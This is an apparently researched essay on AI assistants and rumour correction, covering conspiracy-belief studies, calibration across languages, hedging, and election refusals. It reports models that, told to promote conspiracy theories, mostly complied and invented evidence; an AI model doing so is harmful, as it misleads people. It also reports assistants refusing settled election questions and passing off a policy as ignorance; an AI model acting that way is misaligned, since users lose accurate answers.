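Conversations with an AI may also reduce prejudice. Rand's *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism* describes an experiment with 1,224 Americans who believed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Talking to Claude 3.5 Sonnet weakened the belief, and people who had disliked Jews came to view them more favourably. In a West Bengal study, correcting a divisive message did not undo the hostility it had caused, but the two studies differed in too many ways to show that conversation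 explains the different results.

The evidence from Asia is less encouraging. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) reports an experiment with about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore. The experiment used real photographs with false captions, the same kind of deception as the pictures of Syrian children that circulated around Rainpada. Participants received links, a written explanation, a conversation with a chatbot that guided them with questions, or no help. The chatbot improved immediate discernment the most, but only by about a tenth of a standard deviation.

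A week later, participants judged claims without help, and the advantage had disappeared. The judgments of those who had used the chatbot had worsened relative to the control group's, most sharply in India and Singapore. In India, the decline extended to claims the chatbot had never discussed. People may have relied on the chatbot instead of learning how to check a picture, though the experiment did not establish the reason.

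This is compatible with the lasting effect on conspiracy beliefs. Costello and colleagues asked people about the same theory two months later, which tests whether a change of mind lasted, whereas judging new claims requires a skill. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) also found that the conversations built no lasting ability to judge claims without the AI. The pupils in Bihar who kept their skills for four months had taken a course designed to teach those skills.

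### AI, expert or journalist

*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people believe a correction because it comes from an AI. The 955 participants each held a conspiracy theory or another belief that experts reject, and all of them talked to GPT-4o. The researchers told some that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a human expert. The label made no significant difference to how much their beliefs changed.

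The deception only partly worked. In the expert group, 45% later wrote about their partner as a person, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

A human label did help in a later experiment about COVID-19. For *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (2026), Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues recruited 554 American and British adults with negative views of the vaccine. Some knew they were talking to an AI, Claude Sonnet 4. Others talked to the same model but thought it was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Compared with an unrelated conversation, belief fell by 7.9 points with the AI label and 13.8 with a human one. It did not matter which of the three human roles the researchers used.

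Ballot and colleagues had predicted the opposite, partly because people often think of machines as neutral, but their participants rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. They could do this only in the human-label group, and it may have left that group more trusting in general. The excluded people did not differ significantly in age, education or initial belief.

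The two experiments also differed in subject and date. People may be warier of AI on health than on the assassination of John F. Kennedy, or may have grown warier of it in general. Other research is mixed too. Boissin and colleagues cite a working paper in which corrections were more persuasive when they were attributed to a human expert, and a review that found no consistent advantage for either source. Ballot and colleagues cite studies in which Republicans considered fact-checks less biased when they seemed to come from an AI.

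These results do not support the view that people generally believe a correction more because an AI delivers it. They provide little evidence about corrections from officials, because neither experiment labelled its text as coming from the police or a ministry. A journalist's name might also help less in a country where people think newspapers lie for the government. To find out, researchers would have to give people in such a country the same correction under the name of an AI assistant, a newspaper or the police.

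### The same persuasion with false answers

AI can mislead people as well as correct them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then instructed an AI to argue for or against it. With a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version of GPT-4o gave similar results.

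Participants did not seem to notice when the AI was misleading them. They rated its arguments for a conspiracy theory as stronger than its arguments against one. Their trust in AI also rose more after the misleading conversations, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale, than after those arguing against a conspiracy theory, where it rose by 0.37. Across the paper's four experiments, people who initially trusted AI more moved further in whichever direction the AI argued, while frequent users of AI moved less.

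The researchers then told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. This cut the rise in belief when it promoted a theory to 4.6 points, while the fall when it debunked one remained about 11. Some harm remained because an AI can mislead people with true statements by choosing them selectively or leaving out context. When the researchers asked newer models to promote theories and allowed them to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points.

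A second conversation that corrected the false claims brought belief below its starting level. But everyone misled in the experiment received that correction immediately, whereas a person who gets a wrong answer about a rumour may never ask again. More reassuringly, when participants wrote a mock social media post, debunking greatly reduced their willingness to support the theory publicly, while promotion increased it only slightly, though people may be less careful about sharing a warning about kidnappers than a conspiracy theory.

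These conversations show what an AI can do when told to mislead, but ordinary assistants usually err by accident. Accidental errors can still persuade people, as ChatGPT's wrong verdicts on true headlines did. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, an 80-person experiment by Si, Goyal and colleagues, similarly found that an AI's explanations helped people check claims except when the explanations were wrong but convincing.

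Whether more trust in an assistant does good therefore depends on how often it is right and how much harm its mistakes cause. Let *p* be the share of its answers that are right, *b* the benefit when someone follows a right answer, and *c* the harm when someone follows a wrong one. If people follow right and wrong answers equally often, a fraction *t* of the time, the average benefit per answer is:

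t × [p × b − (1 − p) × c]

Raising *t* increases the benefit from right answers and the harm from wrong ones in the same proportion. If an assistant is right 80% of the time, more trust helps only if a wrong answer does less than four times as much harm as a right answer does good. That may be true when the question is whether a photograph of a politician is doctored, but wrongly confirming that a stranger is a kidnapper could get someone killed. For such questions, it would be safer if people trusted the assistant more when it was right than when it was wrong, which requires answers that let them tell the difference.

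## Accuracy and expressed confidence across languages

An assistant can help people tell its right answers from its wrong ones by expressing more confidence in the right ones. How well this works depends on the assistant's calibration, which differs between languages, and on how people interpret its wording.

### Measuring calibration

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions about rumours (the numbers are invented). It states 90% confidence in 50 answers, and 40 of those are right. It states 60% confidence in the other 50, and 35 of those are right. The assistant is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second, but it looks perfectly calibrated overall because its average confidence is 75% and 75 of its 100 answers are right.

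Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this problem by grouping answers according to their stated confidence, so that errors in opposite directions cannot cancel out:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

N is the total number of answers, and nₖ is the number in group k. The formula takes the absolute gap between the share of right answers and the average stated confidence in each group, weights it by nₖ/N, and adds the results. The example gives 0.5 × |0.80 − 0.90| + 0.5 × |0.70 − 0.60| = 0.10, or 10 percentage points, whereas perfect calibration would give zero.

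An assistant that is right 75% of the time and always states 75% confidence has a calibration error of zero, but users can't tell from its confidence which answers are wrong. Researchers therefore also measure the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. This measure, called AUROC, is 0.5 if confidence is no better than a coin toss at telling right answers from wrong ones, and 1 if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

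A model's stated confidence can be unreliable on hard questions. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) tested how well five recent models' stated confidence separated their right answers to medical questions from their wrong ones. On one of the easier sets, three of the five scored above 0.8. On specialist questions, the scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.61. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 0.41 was below the 0.5 expected by chance, meaning it tended to state more confidence in its wrong answers than in its right ones. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) estimated confidence by combining a model's internal certainty with the consistency of its reasoning. On three sets of fact-checked claims, this gave a lower expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) than asking the model how sure it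 was.

### Accuracy falls faster than confidence outside English

Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, gave 25 models matching questions in English and 13 other languages. Every model was less accurate in every other language than in English. Confidence usually fell too, but on average only half as much (1.8 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for accuracy). These are some of the averages:

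| Language | Change in accuracy from English (points) | Change in confidence (points) | Accuracy at a cutoff that gives 95% in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Hindi | −4.8 | −2.9 | 91.3% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4% |
| Spanish | −1.8 | −0.9 | 93.4% |
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | 93.8% |

The last column shows the practical effect. A developer might set an app to show only answers above a confidence cutoff at which 5% of the answers shown in English are wrong. With the same cutoff in Tamil, 10% of the answers shown would be wrong, and nothing would alert the developer or the users.

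The developer could set a separate cutoff for each language, using a few hundred questions with known answers. But confidence also separates right answers from wrong ones less well in Tamil. To keep its answers 95% accurate, the app could answer 85% of the questions in English but only 60% in Tamil.

The underlying model can matter as much as the language. The eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost 13.6 to 17.8 points in Tamil, while the others lost 2.9 to 5.7.

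The true losses may be larger than the averages suggest, because an AI translated about a fifth of the questions. On one reading test, models scored 15.3 points lower in Tamil than in English when people translated the questions, but only 6.2 points lower when an AI did. Du and colleagues suspect that AI translations stay closer to the English. A rumour written in everyday Tamil is probably further from English than either kind of translation.

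These systems choose among fixed options and return a probability for each, which other software then uses; they are not chat assistants. The tasks included exam questions and sorting requests by topic, so the losses on local rumours could be quite different. Older evidence does show uneven accuracy in ordinary text. Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024), in *Multilingual hallucination gaps*, had six open models write biographies in 19 languages and found that the share of false statements varied, especially between languages with a lot of text online and those with little.

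### Small models that seldom hold back

*Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) tested fact-checking more directly. The researchers gave nine models 5,000 claims, in 47 languages, that professional fact-checkers had already rated true or false. Most of the questions were as simple as "Is this true?", in the language of the claim. They measured how often a model gave a definite verdict and how often those verdicts were right.

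The smallest model, Llama-2 7B, gave a definite verdict on up to 88% of claims, but only about 60% of its verdicts were right. Larger models such as GPT-4o were right in up to 89% of their verdicts, but sometimes gave verdicts on fewer than 40% of claims. Qazi and colleagues compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which less skilled people overestimate their ability.

The comparison is somewhat misleading, because how often a model gives a verdict measures its readiness to answer, not its own estimate of how likely it is to be right. The pattern still matters to users. If these figures are taken at face value, the small model would give about 35 wrong verdicts per 100 claims and the large one about four. But the large model would also give fewer right verdicts, about 36 compared with the small model's 53.

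Models were up to 4.3% less accurate on Hindi and Portuguese claims than on English ones. Five models were 6.2% to 12.1% less accurate on claims about poorer regions of the world than on claims about richer ones. GPT-4o was 3.9% less accurate, which could have been due to chance, but the larger models gave far fewer verdicts on claims about poorer regions. People in those regions may therefore have to choose between a model that often gives no verdict and a cheap one that is often wrong. At late 2024 prices, checking 1,000 claims cost $88.75 with o1-preview, which was highly accurate and frequently gave verdicts, and less than ten cents with the smallest models.

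All nine models are now old, and none could search the web. Current assistants would probably do much better on the same claims, which date from 2023 or earlier and are covered by published fact-checks. The study's method is more useful than its results because it counts unanswered questions separately from wrong answers.

### What people hear in a confident phrase

Small differences in wording can greatly change how people respond. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an AI's answer when it began with different English phrases:

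| Opening phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests that each is based on only about 25 responses. The difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore be due to chance, but the difference between the first phrase and the last is too large for that.

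Expressions of certainty do not have the same effect in every language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had three models answer exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin and say how certain they were. In all five languages, the models often expressed strong certainty in wrong answers. The researchers then recruited 45 bilingual people each for French, German and Japanese, and showed them hard geography questions in both English and their other language. Participants saw only the opening words of an AI's reply and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer. The researchers left out Mandarin because the models had produced too few expressions of weak certainty in it.

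| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's confident answers that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Confident openings people relied on | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| Estimated chance of relying on a wrong answer when GPT-4o sounds confident | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The last row multiplies the first two. It covers only confident answers, which GPT-4o gave less often in Japanese than in English, so the overall risk in Japanese may be lower than the table suggests. However, the same people relied more on hedged answers in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers hedge more in ordinary conversation, and participants may have taken the hedges as politeness. English hedges that developers translate word for word may therefore lose much of their effect.

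Removing confident phrases would not solve the problem. Rathi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied even more on a plain answer than on one that expressed certainty. Nobody in this study read Hindi, Urdu or Swahili, and the participants were online workers fluent in two languages, so developers would need to test their wording again with their intended users.

### Why 90% accuracy can mislead

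Even an accurate assistant can be unreliable when it confirms a rumour. Suppose it is right about 90% of true rumours and 90% of false ones, and people ask about 1,000 rumours, of which 50 are true. It correctly confirms 45 of the true rumours and wrongly confirms 95 of the 950 false ones, so only 45 of its 140 confirmations, or 32%, are right.

If half of the rumours are true, it correctly confirms 450 and wrongly confirms 50, so 90% of its "true" verdicts are right. The assistant is no better than before, but people are asking about a different mix of rumours. If *a* is its accuracy on both kinds of rumour and *r* is the share that are true, the chance that a "true" verdict is right is:

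(a × r) / [a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − r)]

| Share of rumours that are true | "True" verdicts that are right | "False" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 99% |
| 9% | 47% | 99% |
| 30% | 79% | 95% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% |

The 9% row matches the share of true claims among the roughly 137,000 fact-checked claims from which Qazi and colleagues drew their sample. The 30% row matches the share among claims that received a clear verdict from the Ekta tiplines in India. Neither figure measures the share of all rumours that are true, because fact-checkers choose what to publish and people choose what to forward. On X, Grok rated as true about half of the posts people asked it about. The share may be very low for child-kidnapping rumours, since IndiaSpend found no evidence of a kidnapping behind any of the 69 attacks it counted.

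Small losses of accuracy matter more when true rumours are rare. If 5% of rumours were true and an assistant's accuracy fell from 90% to 83%, roughly the loss that Du and colleagues measured in Swahili, only 20% of the rumours it called true would be true. To raise that share to 90% while still recognising 90% of true rumours, the assistant could wrongly confirm only about one in 190 false rumours.

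A test with equal numbers of true and false claims would not reveal this problem. A developer might see 90% accuracy and let the assistant state 90% confidence in every verdict. In a district where most kidnapping warnings are false, its "false" verdicts would not be confident enough and its "true" verdicts would be far too confident. An assistant should therefore require much stronger evidence to confirm a kidnapping than to doubt one.

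### Warnings, hedges, percentages and reasons for doubt

General warnings can lower trust without helping people decide when to rely on an assistant. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared that standard notice with a series of cards explaining particular risks, in an experiment with 500 American adults that used health questions. Average trust in AI for health information was 3.13 out of 5 with the notice and 2.73 with the cards, but people who saw the cards were no more confident about deciding when to use AI. The experiment had no group without a warning, so it cannot show whether the standard notice has any effect.

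A hedge can be more useful than a general warning because it applies to one answer rather than all of them, but its wording matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes earlier research in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, while an impersonal statement of uncertainty worked less well.

People disagree about what confidence percentages mean, even though the numbers seem more precise. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight Americans about confidence ratings. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, so she would not need to.

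The researchers then showed 5,151 American adults a chatbot's answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Some answers included a high- or low-confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), or wording about whether sources agreed. High-confidence answers scored 3.77 out of 5 for perceived accuracy and low-confidence ones 3.62, a small difference. Expressing low confidence reduced belief in both right and wrong answers.

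This is not surprising, because the researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right. The experiment shows how people react to expressed confidence, but not what well-calibrated confidence could achieve. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which reliable expressions of uncertainty improved people's trust and their accuracy on a task.

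Showing an AI's uncertainty in more detail is not always better. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people hard medical questions with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Some participants saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, while others saw a score for each step of the reasoning or for each word. Scores for each word made people agree with the AI more often, and scores for each step made them less likely to check elsewhere. None of the three displays reliably improved participants' accuracy. People may assume from a detailed display that someone has already checked the answer.

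Explaining the reasons for doubt gives people something to act on, but the evidence that it helps is weak. In Warren, Shklovski and colleagues' *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research. One group saw only the verdict and a percentage. Another also read why the AI reached its verdict, and a third read which parts of the evidence made it more or less certain.

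Participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. The type of explanation made no significant difference. People who read about the uncertainty used 32% of the wrong verdicts, compared with 36% for those who saw only the percentage, but this difference could be due to chance. Some participants found the explanations contradictory. Everyone could also open the evidence, which may have made the explanations less important. The explanations described conflicts in the evidence the AI had, whereas the difficulty with a fresh rumour is usually that the relevant evidence hasn't been published yet.

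### Wording for a fresh local rumour

For a new rumour about kidnappers, an answer should separate what the assistant can establish from what it cannot. It might read:

> The photographs in this message are from Syria in 2013 and do not show children from your district. A search at 10 this morning found no police statement or news report of a missing child there, but a new case might not have been reported yet. The school or the police station may know whether any child is missing. Nothing found so far links the men in the village to a kidnapping.

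The answer is definite about the photographs because the evidence shows where they came from. It gives the time of the search so that someone who receives a screenshot in the evening can see that it is out of date, and it names the school for people who would not believe the police. The last sentence matters because even a real kidnapping would not show that a particular stranger was responsible.

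Answering "I'm not sure whether this is true" would be as honest as saying what information is missing, but possibly more dangerous. In the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, unsure verdicts from ChatGPT raised belief in false headlines. My guess is that saying what is missing might avoid this, because it gives readers less reason to treat the doubt as mild support for the rumour. None of these experiments tested such an answer on a local rumour or on people who distrust the police. Giving a percentage would probably be worse, because an assistant with no local reports has little basis for one.

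The answer also has to be short enough for someone to read aloud or translate. In a WhatsApp group, people may pass on only its first sentence, so that sentence should not repeat the alarming claim.

Hedging when the evidence is good can lead people to ignore right answers. In *Show me the evidence*, people used 63% of the verdicts with high stated certainty and 47% of those with low certainty. Suppose an assistant is right about 80 of every 100 claims, and hedging every answer reduces use by the same 16 percentage points whether the answer is right or wrong. People would then ignore about 13 more right answers and about three more wrong ones. That could be worthwhile when a wrong answer might falsely implicate a stranger, but not when the question is where an old photograph came from.

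Warren, Eser and colleagues recommend leaning towards low confidence, partly because people lost the most trust when a confident answer proved wrong. This is reasonable advice for a developer who wants to keep users' trust. But if an assistant hedges as much about the Syrian photographs as about the strangers in the village, parents may keep believing a video that fact-checkers have already traced.

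## Declining to answer election and rumour questions

An assistant can decline to answer when it lacks the evidence to answer confidently. Around India's general election in the spring of 2024, Google and Meta made their assistants decline many political questions, including some whose answers were widely reported. The assistants declined these questions because of company policy rather than a lack of evidence.

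### What Google and Meta blocked

Google announced in December 2023 that it would restrict Gemini's answers to election questions. It began applying the limits in India the following March, according to Google's *Supporting the 2024 Indian General Election* (2024). The news site TechCrunch found that Gemini responded to questions about parties, candidates and politicians with "I'm still learning how to answer this question" and suggested trying Google Search. Gemini still answered some questions that contained typos.

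Meta followed in April, while it was testing Meta AI with a limited number of Indian users. India TV (2024) reported that Meta seemed to use a blocklist, a list of words that trigger a fixed reply. If a question named certain politicians, candidates or officeholders, Meta AI replied that the question might concern a political figure during the elections and linked to the Election Commission of India, which runs the elections.

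A blocklist of names works poorly for rumours. It would block a question about a candidate's age but miss a claim that officials were swapping voting machines in one town, because that claim names nobody.

Google described its limits as a precaution on an important topic. In a TechCrunch report republished by Gamecytus (2024), a Meta spokesperson said that generative AI was new and might not always respond as intended. Caution was reasonable because Microsoft's assistant had already spread false information about elections, according to The Decoder.

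Indian users could also suspect political pressure behind Gemini's refusals to answer election questions. In February 2024, someone asked Gemini whether Prime Minister Modi was a fascist, and it replied that critics had accused him of policies that some called fascist. A minister accused Google of breaking India's IT rules, and in early March the government told large technology firms to get its approval before releasing new AI models. Days later, Google extended its limits on election questions to India. But Google had announced the limits two months before the dispute and applied them in other countries, so the dispute cannot have been the original reason.

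### What the companies do now

Meta lifted its block in June 2024, after the vote, but Google kept its limits, according to the financial news site Benzinga. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot would not name the winner of the Indian election either, although they answered questions about officeholders. Google later extended its limits to the AI summaries in its search results. Gemini still avoided politics, among other subjects, in March 2025, according to Android Authority's *Censorship* (2025).

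By September 2026 Google had changed its approach, at least for the US midterm elections. *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026) says that Gemini and AI Mode, the chatbot built into Google's search page, would provide polling places, registration deadlines and live results. Much of this information comes from state and local governments and from Democracy Works, an American nonprofit. ChatGPT also uses information from Democracy Works, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). Anthropic relies on web search to keep Claude's answers up to date, and used more than 600 prompts to test whether midterm questions triggered a search.

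Assistants have become more accurate on routine voting questions, which weakens the case for refusing to answer them. The American organisation States United tested ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries on routine questions from voters. Its *AI and Elections* (2026) reports factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's in autumn 2025, and none in 402 responses from either in early 2026.

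The second round covered only three states. Accurate answers could still be incomplete. When the researchers asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT omitted declared candidates 88.9% of the time. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports on a study in which nearly a third of assistants' answers about voting were incomplete or outdated.

Most of these improvements depend on an American organisation that collects details from American officials, so they do little for an Indian voter and nothing for anyone asking about a rumour that no official has addressed.

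### How a refusal differs from an abstention

| | Refusal | Abstention |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | The subject, or a word in the question | Evidence that does not settle the question |
| Can it withhold a well-established fact? | Yes | No |
| What would end it | A change of policy | New evidence |
| What it tells the user about the claim | Nothing | That the available evidence is not enough |

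In October 2026, a failure at Google showed how hard it can be for outsiders to tell why an assistant has not answered. When users in the United States asked AI Mode who had won the presidential elections of 2016 and 2024, it named Donald Trump, but when they asked about 2020, it told them to consult the Federal Election Commission. Katz (2026), in *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will*, found that the Gemini app answered the 2020 question by naming Joe Biden.

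*Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that Google blamed the non-answer on a "technical gap". AI Mode checks answers about recent elections against news reports and answers about older ones against historical records, and Google said this process had failed for 2020. If so, AI Mode sent users elsewhere because it had failed to find evidence that was plentiful, so the non-answer was neither a policy refusal nor a proper abstention.

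Molloy (2026), in *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*, thinks this explanation may be true but points out that nobody outside Google can check it. Reporters who connected through Canada and Taiwan got direct answers, and Google did not explain why. AI Mode was again naming Biden as the winner within a day of the first complaints.

### Sending people to an official source

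Google's reply about 2020 and Meta's reply in India both sent people to an official body. This works well when that body decides the matter itself. For example, officials assign polling places, so a voter who thinks the election is rigged still has to vote at the assigned one. States United found that ChatGPT mentioned a state election website in 88.2% of its answers about polling places but in only 33.6% of its answers to other questions.

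Official bodies are less helpful when the claim concerns their own conduct. During the Indian election, Google placed a panel under YouTube videos about voting machines, with a link to the Election Commission's explanation of its safeguards. The explanation may have been correct, but a viewer who suspected the Commission of tampering would have had to trust the Commission to believe it.

In April 2024 the Commission ordered X to remove posts, including some with unverified claims about political opponents. X hid them in India but said it disagreed with the order, according to DW's *X blocks posts in India after election commission order* (2024). The Commission may have had good reasons, and the episode does not show how many Indians distrusted it. But someone who already thought it was silencing critics had little reason to follow Meta AI's link.

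If an assistant only links to the Election Commission, the rumour goes uncorrected unless the user opens the page, finds the relevant passage and believes it. Answering the question and citing the Commission gives users a claim to consider, even if they doubt the source.

Giving people more links doesn't solve this. In February 2026, during the States United study, Google began replacing many of its written answers to election questions with lists of links. The average number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6, but the text shrank from about 225 words to nine, and none of it recommended an official site. People who distrust most institutions would have to choose among nearly ten sources without help, and might open the one they already agreed with.

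Referring people only to the police would be nearly useless when a rumour is about a death in police custody, though it could help when the rumour is about a missing child.

### How people read a non-answer

Some users saw AI Mode's reply about 2020 as political. A writer at *The Philadelphia Inquirer* joked that Google's AI was trying to win a Republican primary, and another critic accused Google of deliberate political intervention. Critics were suspicious because AI Mode had answered the same question about other years, and because Google had recently adopted Trump's new names for the Gulf of Mexico and Lake Ontario on its US maps.

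These reactions came from people who cared enough to post. Many others may have clicked the link and thought no more of it.

In the experiments described earlier, ChatGPT's "unsure" verdicts raised belief in false headlines, but the health workers in Rajasthan trusted ASHABot more because it sometimes admitted that it did not know. The workers had used ASHABot for weeks and could compare its admissions with its answers, which a parent asking about a single rumour cannot do.

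Researchers could measure how people react to refusals by showing them the same false rumour with different replies. One group would see a refusal, another only a link to the police, and a third a reply that declined to judge the rumour but explained what evidence was missing. Researchers could also ask participants how much they trust the police, to find out whether distrustful people are more likely to take a refusal as a sign that someone is hiding the truth.

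It makes sense for an assistant to explain why it is not answering. If the message were "Google does not allow Gemini to discuss candidates", users would at least know that the refusal has no bearing on whether a claim is true. The message Gemini gave in India, that it was still learning, made a policy sound like a lack of knowledge.

### How often leading models guess

An assistant can only abstain at the right times if the model behind it recognises when it does not know something. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often models guess instead. Its test has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, in fields such as law, health and business. The company defines what it calls the hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*:

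wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly. A rate of 59% means the model gave a wrong answer to 59% of those questions and a partial answer or none to the rest.

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
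| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra. The company reported the figures for Opus and for Carbon at high effort in October, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers, so the table does not compare the models under identical conditions.

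In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate at which OpenAI's models guessed had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy when it updated the test in October, so the later figure of 59% does not necessarily mean that guessing has increased.

A model with high accuracy can still guess often. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79%, and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable answered 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it did not get right. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had low accuracy but guessed rarely, at a rate of 8%.

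Which kind of model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Compared with a hypothetical cautious model that answers 50% of the questions correctly and 2% wrongly, and leaves the rest unanswered, Fable gives 29 more right answers per 100 questions, but also 10 more wrong ones. The cautious model does less harm overall if a wrong answer is more than about four times as bad as no answer. Fable is clearly the better choice for a question about an old film, but it may not be for a rumour about kidnappers.

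These rates are only a rough guide to how assistants handle rumours, because the test questions cover established facts, while the truth about a new local rumour may not be known to anyone. Grok, at least, seldom declined to give a verdict in Wack and Warren's sample.

### When to confirm, deny or give no verdict

Scoring the harm of each kind of mistake can give a rule for when to offer a verdict. Suppose wrongly confirming a kidnapping rumour scores 100, because a crowd might kill an innocent person, and wrongly denying it scores 20, because parents might stop watching their children closely. Giving no verdict scores 2, and a right verdict scores 0. These scores are illustrative, and people could reasonably choose others.

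If *p* is the probability that the rumour is true, the expected costs are:

- confirm: 100 × (1 − p)
- deny: 20 × p
- give no verdict: 2

Confirming a rumour is better than giving no verdict when 100 × (1 − *p*) is less than 2, that is, when *p* is above 98%. Denying it is better when 20 × *p* is less than 2, that is, when *p* is below 10%. Between 10% and 98%, the assistant should give no verdict. If it always had to choose a side, it would do best to confirm any rumour that is more than 83% likely to be true, and up to one in six of those confirmations would be wrong.

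The rule assumes that people understand a non-answer correctly. Suppose instead that 5% of those who ask about a false rumour take the lack of a verdict as confirmation. The expected cost of giving no verdict then rises to:

2 + 0.05 × 100 × (1 − p) = 7 − 5p

Denying is now better if 20p is less than 7 − 5p, so the assistant should deny any rumour that is less than 28% likely to be true. The threshold for confirming hardly changes.

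| Share who take no verdict on a false rumour as confirmation | Deny below | Confirm above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 98.0% |
| 1% | 14% | 98.0% |
| 5% | 28% | 97.9% |
| 10% | 40% | 97.8% |
| 20% | 55% | 97.5% |

Under the policy in the last row, an assistant would deny some rumours that were more likely true than false. That would be a bad policy, because people would soon notice the false denials and stop believing the true ones. The model leaves out this loss of trust. It would be better to make the non-answer clearer, so that fewer people misread it.

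When most rumours are false, an assistant needs very strong evidence to confirm one. Under this rule, the 90% accurate assistant in the previous section should not confirm rumours even if half of them were true. If 5% were true, it would need evidence at least 931 times as likely to appear when a rumour is true as when it is false. A named parent and a school register might be strong enough evidence, but another forwarded video would not be.

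An assistant can follow the rule only if it is well calibrated. If it confirms rumours when it is 98% confident but is right about only 90% of them, the average loss per confirmation is 10, five times the loss from giving no verdict.

The thresholds should also vary with the subject. For a flood warning, a false alarm might do 5 units of harm and a false denial 100. If giving no verdict still did 2, the assistant should confirm the warning when it is more than 60% likely to be true and deny it only when it is less than 2% likely.

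A policy refusal does not depend on *p*. When an assistant refuses to name the winner of a past election, the user gets no answer, even though there was almost no risk of a wrong one. A company may prefer this because a wrong answer can embarrass it in public, while a refusal mostly harms the user. Companies that compete for users are also tempted to let their models guess, since a model that often admits ignorance can seem less capable than one that guesses.

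### What an abstention can still offer

Giving no verdict does not have to mean giving no help. Suppose that a crowd has stopped some strangers, as at Rainpada, and someone sends an assistant their photograph and asks whether they are kidnappers. It could reply:

> You can't tell from this photograph who these men are. No report found so far names them or mentions a missing child nearby. You could ask the men where they come from and phone someone there who knows them. You could also ask parents and the school whether every child is safe. Until then, it's best to call the police, take the children home and keep the crowd away from the men. Nobody should hurt them, even if a child is missing.

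The reply names the evidence that would settle the question, some of which people could get within minutes without relying on the police. The safety advice is sound whether or not the rumour is true. If the men are innocent, it protects them from the crowd, and if they are kidnappers, the children are at home and the police are on their way. Advice like this reduces the harm of giving no verdict, so the better an assistant's advice is when it abstains, the more often it should abstain. If that harm fell from 2 to 1, and nobody misread the reply, the assistant should confirm the rumour only when its probability is above 99% and deny it only when its probability is below 5%.

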